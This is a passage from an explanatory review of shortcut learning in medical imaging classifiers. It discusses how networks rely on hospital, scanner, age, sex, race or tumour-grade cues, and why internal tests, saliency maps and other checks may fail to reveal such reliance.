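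Waiv, the company that employs the researchers, has released two of the retrained models. The researchers acknowledge that the robustness index is only a proxy for how well a classifier works at a new hospital. PathoROB's experiment, which gradually strengthens the link between centre and diagnosis, would be a natural next test. It would show whether classifiers built on the retrained models make fewer errors when the training data are badly collected.

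Smaller changes may also help. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to a foundation model using strongly altered images, and found fewer signs of dataset-specific information in the resulting features. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* reports controlled experiments that varied the staining and scanning of soft tissue tumours. Some foundation models, including Virchow and TITAN, were fairly robust to this variation, particularly when the training set included a few slides with varied stains.

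Testers can also vary the stain by computer. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, simulate staining conditions with known, measured properties, so that testers can trace a change in a classifier's output to a particular property of the stain. This complements but cannot replace tests at unfamiliar sites, where many things change at once. The foundation models tested in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) became less accurate, and their accuracy varied more, when the test slides were kept dissimilar from the training slides.

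### When the cue is in the tumour

Even if every laboratory stained and scanned its slides identically, a classifier could still predict a mutation without detecting its effects. Biological characteristics of tumours often occur together, so the classifier could detect a different characteristic instead. In a study of more than 8,000 patients, Dawood and colleagues (2026) found that a classifier trained to predict one biomarker (a measurable feature such as a mutation or a receptor) may rely on another biomarker or on the tumour's grade.

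Suppose a hospital has 500 high-grade tumours, 60% of them with a certain mutation, and 500 low-grade tumours, 20% of them with it. A classifier that recognises only the grade will give a high score to 75% of the tumours with the mutation and 33% of those without it. Its AUC for the mutation will be 0.5 + (0.75 − 0.33)/2, or about 0.71, across all the tumours, but only 0.5 among tumours of the same grade.

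Stain normalisation would not remove this cue, because it is in the tissue, and preserved-site cross-validation would not reveal it. If the mutation is linked to grade in the same way everywhere, the classifier will reach about 0.71 at every hospital with a similar mix of tumours. For the mutations that remained predictable in Howard and colleagues' study, the networks therefore probably did not rely only on the hospital's signature, but they may have detected something that tends to accompany the mutation.

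Whether this matters depends on the use. A pathologist already reports the grade, so a doctor would learn nothing new about the mutation from the classifier in the example. The classifier would also fail in a clinical trial that enrolled only patients with high-grade tumours, even if the trial used the same laboratory and scanner as the training data. It would give every patient a high probability of having the mutation and could not identify the 40% without it. Some of those patients might then receive a drug that could not help them.

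To check for this, a researcher can calculate the AUC separately for each grade, or for patients with the same status on the other biomarkers. This check has the same limits as matching the hip X-rays. In particular, if the mutation itself makes tumours more abnormal, comparing tumours of the same grade removes some of the real evidence of the mutation.

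## Age, sex and race as cues in medical images

A classifier can use a patient's age, sex or race to predict a diagnosis, much as it can use a tumour's grade to predict a mutation that often occurs with it. Most diseases are more common in some groups than in others, and a medical image often reveals which group a patient belongs to. These cues are harder to judge than a ruler or a metal marker because doctors also consider a patient's age and sex, so a classifier that does the same isn't necessarily making a mistake.

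### A heart failure classifier that learned age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, built a dataset in which relying on age was clearly a mistake. They started with 1,296 Michigan hospital patients whose lungs had suddenly stopped supplying enough oxygen. Heart failure and pneumonia are two common causes, and at least two clinicians used each patient's charts and X-rays to judge which of these the patient had.

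The researchers then chose 528 of these patients for training, so that everyone with heart failure was at least 63 and everyone without it was younger. Age therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly in training, as the source of the images did in many early COVID-19 datasets. In the test set of 111 patients, age was unrelated to heart failure.

A network trained on this set in the usual way reached an AUC of 0.66 for heart failure. The same scores distinguished older from younger patients with an AUC of 0.81, so they indicated age better than they indicated the disease.

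The proposed remedy has two stages. The researchers first trained the whole network to recognise pneumonia, using patients from the same hospital among whom pneumonia was unrelated to age. They then froze everything except the last layer, a weighted sum of 1,024 features, and trained only that layer to predict heart failure from the skewed data. Doctors look for fluid in the lungs when they consider either disease, so features learned for pneumonia should also help with heart failure. Features for age don't help predict pneumonia in the first group of patients, so the first stage of training doesn't favour them.

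Jabbour and colleagues compared this with simpler versions:

| Training before the skewed data | Layers trained on the skewed data | AUC for heart failure | AUC of the same scores for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | All | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Photographs and two large X-ray collections | All | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Photographs and two large X-ray collections | Last only | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| The same, then pneumonia without the skew | Last only | 0.84 | 0.73 |

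Two-thirds of the improvement came from pretraining on other X-rays and freezing most of the network, before the pneumonia stage. The test set was too small to measure each step's gain precisely, but the overall gain from 0.66 to 0.84 was statistically significant.

The remedy reduced the reliance on age but did not remove it. In a test set where heart failure is unrelated to age, a score based only on signs of heart failure should predict age with an AUC of about 0.5, but the best version's AUC was still 0.73.

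The evidence that the age skew caused the original poor performance is also weaker than the headline result suggests. A network trained on a similar number of patients without the skew did better, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.20). The effect was clear on the two larger public collections, where the diagnosis was pneumonia. Linking pneumonia to sex instead of age lowered the AUC from 0.78 to 0.53 on one collection and from 0.82 to 0.63 on the other.

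In another experiment, the researchers kept the same patients but blurred each image by an amount that depended on the diagnosis. With the most easily detected blur, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.53, the remedy gave 0.69, and training on data without this link gave 0.82. The remedy helped little when the researchers also strongly linked the blur to pneumonia. Using it therefore requires data on a related disease that are largely free of the same skew, and such data may be hard to find when the skew involves age.

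### Recognising race

Age and sex visibly change the body, but radiologists generally believed that an X-ray could not reveal a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed that neural networks could identify it very accurately. The researchers used patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a genetic one.

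Networks trained on chest X-rays from one of three collections (Boston, Stanford, or Emory University in Atlanta) identified Black patients with an AUC of at least 0.98 on new patients from the same collection and above 0.95 on the other two. Networks could also tell Black from White patients on chest CT scans, mammograms, and X-rays of the neck and hand.

The researchers tested several possible explanations. For most of them, they tried to predict race from the suspected cue alone, without the image:

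| Information used | AUC for race | AUC from the images |
|---|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 | 0.98 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 | 0.97 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, diagnoses and build together | 0.65 | above 0.95 |

Networks also recognised race when the X-ray showed no disease, and when the researchers clipped the brightest pixels to hide differences in bone density. No single region was essential. Networks were usually almost as accurate with one-ninth of the image, and the parts outside the lungs were more informative than the lungs. Networks trained on images filtered to keep only fine detail still recognised race well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

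These results rule out the recorded traits as a full explanation, but not finer physical differences. Body mass index is a crude measure of build, and Gichoya and colleagues could not check whether some bone remained visible after the clipping. A network trained on data in which diseases were equally distributed between the groups had an AUC of only 0.75, which is less consistent with the other results. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so a smaller training set may explain some of this drop.

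Jabbour and colleagues had reached an AUC of only 0.66 for race on their Michigan patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that pretraining on other X-ray collections may have interfered. A simpler explanation is that the Michigan network was trained on fewer than 1,000 patients, about 9% of them Black, whereas the three large collections each held more than 50,000 patients.

### Race and the way an X-ray was taken

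Gichoya and colleagues doubted that the networks relied on differences in how hospitals had imaged each group, because the results carried over to other hospitals and held within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment. They note that in two of the collections, all patients were X-rayed in the same places by the same procedures, "presumably independently of race".

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Lotter, 2024) challenges that presumption. Lotter found that image processing and the view (front to back or back to front) affect how networks recognise race. Two patients in the same hospital can have different views if only one of them needs a portable machine. If 60% of Black patients and 45% of White patients had portable X-rays, for example, the view alone would predict race with an AUC of 0.575. This is far below 0.98, so the view could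 be only part of the explanation. But a network that relied on the view could still pass an external test, as could one that relied on the word "PORTABLE" on the pneumonia X-rays.

Lotter's second finding, which matters more for patients, is that correcting for differences in how X-rays were taken and processed reduced an underdiagnosis bias. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had reported this bias in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, finding that classifiers were more likely to wrongly call Black and female patients healthy than White and male ones. A gap between racial groups can therefore come partly from how the images were collected, and a developer who tried only to remove race from the network might miss that cause.

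Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, removed the visible anatomy by counting only how many pixels had each level of grey. These counts alone carried information about race. The counts depend on both the patient's body and the machine's settings and software, so the result doesn't show which of the two the information came from.

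The evidence from ultrasound points more clearly to indirect cues. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks identified age and sex accurately from heart videos, including videos from another institution. They identified race less accurately, and those results did not transfer reliably. The researchers conclude that the networks predicted race through other characteristics that differed between racial groups. X-rays may contain information that heart videos lack, so this finding doesn't refute Gichoya and colleagues' result.

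### Detecting race and using it

Being able to detect race satisfies only one of the four conditions for harm. Gichoya and colleagues nevertheless wrote that medical classifiers appear to use this ability to produce different outcomes for different racial groups, although their study didn't measure any new gaps in performance. To test this in an earlier version of the paper, they froze the features of a network trained to detect disease and trained a new last layer to predict race from them. The new layer could predict race, and they took this as a sign that the network had learned about race and used it in its diagnoses.

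Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, the preprint of their chest X-ray study, showed why the test is insufficient. They repeated it on Stanford images with four networks, two of which had never learned anything about disease:

| Network that supplied the features | AUC, Asian | AUC, Black | AUC, White |
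|---|---|---|---|
| Disease detector, trained on all patients | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Disease detector, trained on White patients only | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A new last layer predicted race as well from the features of the network trained on everyday photographs, which included no X-rays, as from the disease detector's features. The new layer learns to find race in the features, so its success doesn't show what the original last layer used. Suppose a network computes one feature that reflects fluid in the chest and another that reflects race. The original last layer could give the race feature a weight of zero in the disease score, and a new layer could still predict race perfectly.

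Glocker and colleagues then examined how the features of a Stanford disease detector varied between patients. Patients with and without disease differed most along one direction, and younger patients tended to lie towards the healthy end of it. The researchers saw no such pattern for sex or race. However, the scores for fluid around the lungs were slightly shifted for Black patients, and the researchers warn that their method could miss weak links.

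### Differences between the patients

A classifier can also have different error rates in two groups because the patients differ in other ways. Suppose it wrongly calls 35% of ill patients under 50 healthy, because their disease is usually milder, but only 15% of older ones. If a quarter of the ill patients in one racial group and half in another are under 50, the classifier will miss 20% of ill patients in the first group and 25% in the second, even if it cannot detect race.

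The racial groups in the datasets differed in age and disease prevalence. In the Stanford collection, Black patients were on average five to eight years younger than Asian and White patients, and 33% of their images showed fluid around the lungs, compared with 41% for White patients. Glocker and colleagues therefore drew new test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and the same prevalence of disease.

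They had set the threshold so that 20% of all patients with an abnormality were wrongly classed as having none. In the original test sets, the rate for Black patients was 3 percentage points higher than this at Stanford and 5 points higher in Boston. With the new test sets, the gap disappeared at Stanford and shrank greatly in Boston. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other had shown similar gaps, which also suggests that the mix of test patients was largely responsible.

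The gap remained for fluid around the lungs. The classifiers flagged fewer Black patients, both with and without fluid, and the Stanford classifier also ranked them less accurately. Resampling can't correct wrong labels, so the comparison could still be misleading if doctors missed the condition more often in Black patients.

A gap can be harmful even if age explains it. In the example above, the second group would still have more missed cases. But the explanation affects the remedy, since hiding race from the classifier would not help young patients with mild disease.

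### Changing how strongly a network encodes age

Brown and colleagues go further in their shortcut testing by changing the network itself. They add a second output that predicts age from the same features used for the diagnosis. During training, they can use this output to make the shared features carry more information about age, or reverse its effect so that the features carry less. They train many networks this way and measure how accurately each network's features predict age and how much its error rates differ between age groups.

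If the performance gap widens as the features carry more information about age, the network is probably using age as a shortcut, but if the gap stays the same, it probably has another cause. Brown and colleagues found that networks often encode age or sex without this causing the performance gap. This result should be interpreted with some care, because forcing a network to discard age can also damage features it needs for the diagnosis.

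Doctors can't reliably tell a patient's sex or race from a brain scan, so inspecting a few heatmaps is unlikely to reveal that a network uses either. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) studied X-rays and brain scans with OSCAR, a method that compares three networks. The first is the disease classifier under test, the second is a similar classifier trained on data in which the disease is equally common in both sexes, and the third predicts sex.

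For each network, the researchers divide the image into regions, rank the regions by their influence on the output, and combine the rankings across all test images. If the tested classifier relies on sex, its ranking should resemble that of the sex predictor. But some regions may matter for both sex and disease. The researchers therefore also calculate a partial correlation, which measures how much two rankings have in common beyond what each shares with the balanced classifier:

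partial r = (r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Suppose the tested classifier (T) and the sex predictor (S) have a correlation of 0.72, which looks suspicious. If the balanced classifier (B) has a correlation of 0.9 with T and 0.8 with S, the partial correlation between T and S controlling for B is zero, because 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 accounts for the whole correlation.

The researchers applied this method to Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans, and to fluid around the lungs and sex in chest X-rays. The correlations varied with how strongly the researchers had linked sex to the disease in training. An earlier study by the group had found signs of sex and race shortcuts in Alzheimer's classifiers. Both results are correlational, since two networks can use the same part of the brain for different reasons. Achara and colleagues add some evidence of a causal role, since reducing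 the influence of the suspect regions narrowed the performance gaps.

### Corrections that worked at home

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of how encoding relates to these gaps. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, one for each combination of four labels (no finding, fluid around the lungs, enlarged heart and collapsed lung), four characteristics (age, race, sex, and sex and race combined), six training methods, 12 settings per method and three random starts. They then tested them on collections from Stanford, NIH, Spain and Vietnam, and on a second set of NIH images. Smaller experiments used photographs of skin and the retina.

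The researchers measured the gap between two groups in how often ill patients were called healthy, the more dangerous error. Between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100, the gap was as large as 30 percentage points.

Networks whose features revealed more about a characteristic tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age with the label "no finding", 0.71 for race with fluid around the lungs, and 0.59 for sex with collapsed lungs. This is evidence that the networks used the characteristics, but it is weaker than shortcut testing would provide. The researchers varied general training settings rather than directly controlling how much the features revealed, so the settings could have changed both the features and the gaps without one causing the other. The groups also differed in prevalence, which can create a gap for the reasons Glocker and colleagues describe.

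Several corrections worked well in Boston. One, GroupDRO, concentrates training on the group with the worst results. Another, DANN, trains a second network to identify the patient's group from the main network's features, and trains the main network to produce features that prevent this. Ordinary networks missed cases of enlarged heart at rates that differed by 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest adults. These methods closed the gap with little change in AUC.

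The improvement often failed to carry over to other hospitals. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but those with smaller gaps in Boston often did not have smaller gaps elsewhere. In five of the 16 combinations of label and characteristic that Yang and colleagues examined, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In another three, the relationship between gaps in Boston and gaps elsewhere was positive but weak.

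The gap in error rates between two groups at a new hospital equals the gap at the old hospital plus the difference in how much each group's error rate changes. For example, a network trained at Stanford made dangerous errors at almost the same rate for men and women there. In Boston, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, which left a gap of about 3 points. Closing the gap at Stanford could not have prevented this, because such a correction does not ensure that a change of hospital affects both groups equally.

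The hospitals differed enough that large changes are unsurprising. Patients over 80 accounted for 23% of the images in the Spanish collection but only 1% at NIH. The share of images labelled "no finding" ranged from 10% at Stanford to 54% at NIH. Yang and colleagues measured the combined effect of all these differences, so they can't say which ones widened the gaps.

### Which networks did better elsewhere

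A developer normally has to choose a network before seeing data from the hospitals that will use it. Yang and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing among networks whose AUC in Boston was close to the best. Networks from whose features the patient's group was hardest to predict had smaller gaps elsewhere, on average, than networks chosen for having the smallest gap in Boston. Of the six training methods, DANN gave the smallest average gap elsewhere.

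This is useful evidence for reducing demographic information, but it is an average over 42 combinations of external dataset, label and characteristic. Only one external collection, Stanford's, recorded race. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹⁴ comes from comparing repeated random resamples of the same 42 results, so it is weak evidence of how often the advantage would appear at other hospitals.

In pathology, the FAIR-Path team found similar gaps between demographic groups in about 29% of the diagnostic tasks it examined. FAIR-Path, a training method published in December 2025, builds on contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to images with the same label and different features to images with different labels. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, reports that the method reduced such gaps by up to 88.5%.

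The review attributes lower accuracy in identifying types of lung cancer in African American patients to datasets with too few such patients. A shortage of examples can reduce accuracy even if the network doesn't use race. An apparent racial cue in a slide may also come from the hospital, as Howard and colleagues' results for ancestry suggest.

### Whether to remove the information

A numerical example illustrates the case against removing age. Suppose 30% of a hospital's older patients and 5% of its younger ones have an enlarged heart, and the hospital X-rays equal numbers of each group. A certain sign appears in 80% of patients with the condition and 20% of those without it, whatever their age. The classifier flags anyone whose probability of having the condition is above 20%.

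| Patients | Correct probability with the sign | Cases missed if the classifier uses age | Output with the sign if it ignores age | Cases missed if it ignores age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 63% | 20% | 46% | 20% |
| Younger | 17% | 100% | 46% | 20% |

A classifier that uses age gives correct probabilities but misses every younger patient with the condition. One that ignores age misses the same share of cases in both groups, but its probabilities are too low for older patients and far too high for younger ones. Among 1,000 younger patients, the classifier that ignores age would catch 40 of the 50 cases and raise 190 false alarms. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up test. The hospital could also keep the correct probabilities and set a lower threshold for younger patients.

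Yang and colleagues found that, for the label "no finding", those of their networks with smaller gaps in error rates between age groups had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85). They also warn that forcing error rates to be equal can make a classifier worse for every group.

Sex and age can cause disease, and Yang and colleagues suggest that when they do, a classifier should rely on them only as much as their effect justifies. In the tasks they studied, race may instead affect disease indirectly, for instance through poverty, and such links can vary between places and change over time. This makes race a riskier cue than sex or age for a classifier used at a new hospital.

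Gichoya and colleagues argue that removing information about race from medical images could be impossible, since networks still recognised race after so many changes to the picture. They recommend measuring performance separately for each group and designing classifiers to produce equal outcomes. *Drop the shortcuts*, a 2024 study of chest X-rays and brain scans, reports more encouraging results. Altering training images to disguise demographic cues made race and other characteristics harder to detect and reduced the gaps between groups. Partly removing these cues may therefore be useful even if removing them completely is impossible.

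In some tasks, removing demographic cues may make little difference. *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* describes a classifier that uses the text of pathology reports to identify where a cancer started. Few of its features were also useful for predicting race, and removing them changed its accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points in the three largest racial groups. Kim and colleagues found a similar result for sex in chest X-rays.

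In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, one of the lead researchers on Yang and colleagues' study told MIT that hospitals with enough data should train models on their own patients. Those patients would still need to include enough people from each group. For example, only 1% of the images in NIH's collection are from people over 80, so it would be a poor source for learning how well a classifier works for that age group.

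## Why the available data often cannot reveal a shortcut

A test can reveal a shortcut only if it includes patients who have the cue without the disease or the disease without the cue. Such patients are rare or missing in the datasets from which classifiers learn shortcuts, just as patients over 80 are rare or missing in NIH's collection.

### When two models agree on every record

Imagine an archive of chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain and nobody else does. One model detects the air around the lung, and another detects only the drain. If both work perfectly, they give the same answer for every X-ray in the archive. Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and any other statistic calculated from those answers and the diagnoses are therefore identical for both models. A random test set, more cross-validation or a million more X-rays from the same source would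 not distinguish the models, because drain and disease would coincide there too.

The two models give different answers only for patients who have a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung. The drain detector misclassifies all of these patients, so its error rate equals their share of all patients. That share is zero in the archive. In an emergency department where 20% of patients have a collapsed lung and nobody has a drain yet, the share is 20%, and the drain detector misses every collapsed lung.

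Real models make mistakes, and they often make fewer on the available data when they use the shortcut. Drains are easy to see, so the drain detector may well score higher on the archive than a model that detects the disease itself, and a developer who chooses by score will choose the drain detector.

To tell the models apart, a tester needs information from outside the archive. This could be X-rays of patients who have the disease but no drain, such as those not yet treated. It could also be images that differ only in the cue, like the photographs Winkler and colleagues took of the same moles with and without ink. A third source is knowledge of how the data arose. A doctor who knows that drains go in after the diagnosis can say without any test that a classifier for untreated patients should not rely on them, but she cannot tell from this whether a particular classifier does.

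### Ten patients out of 200

In most archives, the cue and the disease coincide often but not always. Suppose a test set contains 200 patients with a disease, of whom 190 show the cue and 10 do not. The classifier detects the disease in 186 of the 190 with the cue and 5 of the 10 without it. Its overall sensitivity is 191 out of 200, or 95.5%, but its sensitivity among patients without the cue is 50%.

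The 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is fairly narrow, at about 92% to 98%. For patients without the cue, it is about 19% to 81%, so the classifier could be nearly useless for them or reasonably good. Narrowing that interval to 10 percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 100 such patients. At the same proportions, the test set would need about 2,000 patients with the disease, or about 40,000 patients in all if the prevalence were 5%.

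Ten patients are still enough to show that something is wrong. If the classifier found 98% of cases in both groups, its chance of missing five or more of the ten would be about one in a million. But someone must first have recorded which patients show the cue. Missing that many also wouldn't prove that the classifier uses the cue, because patients without it may be harder to diagnose, as those with untreated collapsed lungs may be.

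The overall score also puts a limit on how bad a subgroup's result can be. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, give the formula

lowest possible subgroup sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S)/x

where S is the overall sensitivity and x is the subgroup's share of the patients. This is the result if every missed case belongs to the subgroup. In the example, S is 0.955 and x is 0.05, so the classifier could have found as few as one of the ten patients without the cue and still had the same overall sensitivity.

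### The same skew in the training and test data

A test set can hide a shortcut even when the cue and the disease are only moderately linked, as a study of photoacoustic scanners shows. These newer scanners send laser pulses into the body and record the ultrasound waves that tissue gives off as it absorbs the light. In *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) examined four scanners of the same model. The scanners differed in sensor noise, laser energy and broken or mistimed sensors, among other things, and left recognisable traces in the images.

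The researchers then trained networks on calf images taken with two of the devices from 295 people, about half of whom had peripheral artery disease, in which narrowed arteries reduce the blood supply to the legs. They first corrected the known faults, which made the images from the two devices look much more alike. A network could still identify the device with an AUC of 1.0, or 0.98 from a 3 by 3 mm patch of tissue. Diagnosing the disease was much harder, with an AUC of about 0.77.

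Bender and colleagues varied the link between device and disease, as measured by the phi coefficient, which is 0 when the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 when the device perfectly predicts disease. If half the people are ill and each device images half of them, a phi of 0.5 means that 75% of the people imaged on one device are ill, compared with 25% on the other. Ranking people by device alone then gives an AUC of 0.75, almost as good as the classifier's 0.77.

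Networks trained with a phi of −0.5 between device and diagnosis did well only on test sets where the link was at least as strong in the same direction. Their AUC fell steadily as the link weakened and then reversed. Networks trained without a link did about equally well on every test set. The bias was already noticeable at a link strength of 0.25, and when device and diagnosis matched perfectly in training, the networks classified people by device alone.

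A dataset with equal numbers of ill and healthy people can still contain a shortcut if the two groups are divided unevenly between devices. If the training and test data have the same skew, the internal score looks excellent even if the classifier relies on the device. Bender and colleagues therefore recommend reporting performance at several strengths of the link between device and diagnosis. This requires enough ill and healthy people from each device, so it is impossible when one device imaged all the patients and another imaged all the healthy volunteers.

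Even a study that uses only one device can contain a shortcut. Sensors wear out and technicians update software, so if a hospital images its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, changes in the machine may reveal the diagnosis. A developer would have to know the order of recruitment to suspect this.

The two devices in the disease experiments were different versions of the model, only one of which had European approval. This is a limitation because two devices of the same version might be harder to tell apart.

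### Networks that differ only in their random start

Bender and colleagues created their shortcut by changing the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) show in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that networks trained on identical data can also rely on different cues. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on an internal test but behave differently elsewhere.

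In an underspecified problem, the signs of disease may be enough for a correct diagnosis, so a model that ignores the shortcut can score as well as one that uses it. The internal test then gives the developer no reason to prefer either model, and something as arbitrary as the random numbers at the start of training can decide which one results. In the first section's invented ward and clinic, by contrast, knowing the scanner improved the best possible prediction, so training favored classifiers that used it.

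To test this, D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. The networks differed only in the random numbers used at the start of the final training stage. Their AUCs varied more on 287 images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the 3,712 images of the ordinary test set, and the smaller sample did not readily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four camera types in the training data but clearly differed in calibration on the new one.

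A similar experiment with ten classifiers of skin conditions gave weaker results. The classifiers differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall, but chance could explain this for three of the four types the researchers tested. For the fourth, the p-value was 0.03, which is weak evidence after four tests, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

The clearest medical example uses hospital records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours in advance. Doctors diagnose it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, which staff usually measure in the morning with other routine tests. Staff may order extra tests at other times when a patient worries them. The time of a test and the other tests ordered with it can therefore reveal their concern, much as an urgent order did for the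 hip X-rays.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 networks, using three designs and five random starts for each. On the ordinary test set, all 15 scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on a 100-point measure that rewards finding cases with few false alarms. When the researchers changed the recorded time of day in the test data and removed all blood tests outside a basic panel, the scores fell and spread further apart. In a comparison of two networks that differed only in their random start, one network's risk estimates changed far more than the other's, and the decisions that flipped in each were mostly for different patients or moments.

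Some of the drop may be legitimate, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contained medical information. But these reasons can't explain why two networks of the same design responded so differently to the same changes. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test set, so a network could score well there whether or not it used the time.

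The result of such a stress test applies only to the trained network that was tested, not to the training procedure, so a developer who retrains a classifier on the same data has to repeat the test.

### Explanation methods and unsuspected cues

Explanation methods such as saliency maps may distinguish two models that agree on every record. A saliency map can show how a model's output would change if part of the image changed, and a model that detects drains should be sensitive to different parts than one that detects disease. The map is useful only if it is accurate and the viewer recognises the highlighted part as a problem.

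*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested both conditions by planting cues in hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. One task was to estimate the maturity of a child's bones from a hand X-ray. In some training sets, the researchers added a hospital tag reading "MGH" to every image from children who had not reached puberty. In others, they added stripes or blurred the background.

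They then tested whether each network used the cue by adding it to images the network had placed in other classes and counting how often the prediction switched to the class linked with the cue. A network counted as faulty if the prediction switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The table gives the results of four ways of drawing saliency maps for the tag on hand X-rays. The figures measure how similar two maps look, and Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The ideal map highlights only the tag.

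| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it, but they also highlighted it considerably when the network ignored it. For dog photographs, the Gradient maps of the network that ignored the tag were closer to the ideal map (0.76) than those of the network that relied on it (0.71). A highlighted side marker or ruler is therefore weak evidence that a network relies on it, unless a second test confirms this. DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test by swapping the markers.

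The last row covers a user who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. With Guided Backprop, the faulty network's maps looked much like the sound network's. The other methods produced less similar maps, but a user with only one network could not make that comparison, and an unfamiliar pattern would not point to a missing tag. None of the methods reliably exposed reliance on the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. Sharpness is also one of the cues Zhang and colleagues found in the COVIDx images.

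Adebayo and colleagues tested two other explanation methods. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them specifically, with fewer false alarms than the maps, but had trouble detecting the blur. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a particular prediction. They helped when the user already knew the cue and chose a test image that contained it.

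Finally, the researchers asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The researchers warned some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation shown | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning |
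|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the faulty network but did not lead them to reject it. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV rejected it. Influence functions did not help people distinguish the two networks. Radiologists looking at X-rays might do better, because they know which parts of an image should matter.

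*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanation methods may be able to reveal unknown cues. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from networks that rely on a planted cue with explanations from networks that don't. This comparison can show that the explanations contain a trace of the cue, but a hospital that has only one classifier and doesn't suspect a shortcut has no shortcut-free network to compare it with.

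Achara and colleagues used a method called OSCAR to compare the image regions important for disease and for sex. It can detect cues that people can't see. In their most skewed chest X-ray experiment, the women in the training data had fluid around the lungs and the men did not, except in 50 of the 10,000 images. For one network design, the partial correlation between the disease classifier and the sex predictor was about 0.9, and it moved towards zero as the researchers added more exceptions.

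Sex was almost as predictable from the balanced classifier's features (AUC 0.91) as from those of the most skewed one (0.92), so OSCAR tracked reliance on sex much better than a test of what the features encode. However, OSCAR requires a record of each patient's sex and enough exceptions to the link between sex and fluid to train a balanced network for comparison. If every patient with fluid had been a woman and every patient without it a man, nobody could have trained that network.

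### What each test can miss

The table compares the main tests used in the seven cases.

| Test | Example | What it needs | What it can show | A shortcut that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | Zech and colleagues, pneumonia | New records from the training sources | Performance while those sources stay the same | Any cue that keeps its link with the diagnosis there |
| External test | DeGrave and colleagues, COVID-19 | Labelled records from other sources | Whether performance holds at those sources | A cue with the same link elsewhere, such as a chest drain |
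| Cross-validation by site | Howard and colleagues, tumour slides | Several sites, preferably with similar mixes of diagnoses | How much the score depends on familiar sites | A cue common to all sites, such as tumour grade |
| Matching | Badgeley and colleagues, hip fractures | Records of the confounders and enough similar patients | Whether the model can distinguish patients who are alike in those respects | A cue nobody recorded |
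| Paired images | Winkler and colleagues, ink on moles | The same patient with and without the cue | Whether the cue itself changes the output | Any cue the tester did not change |
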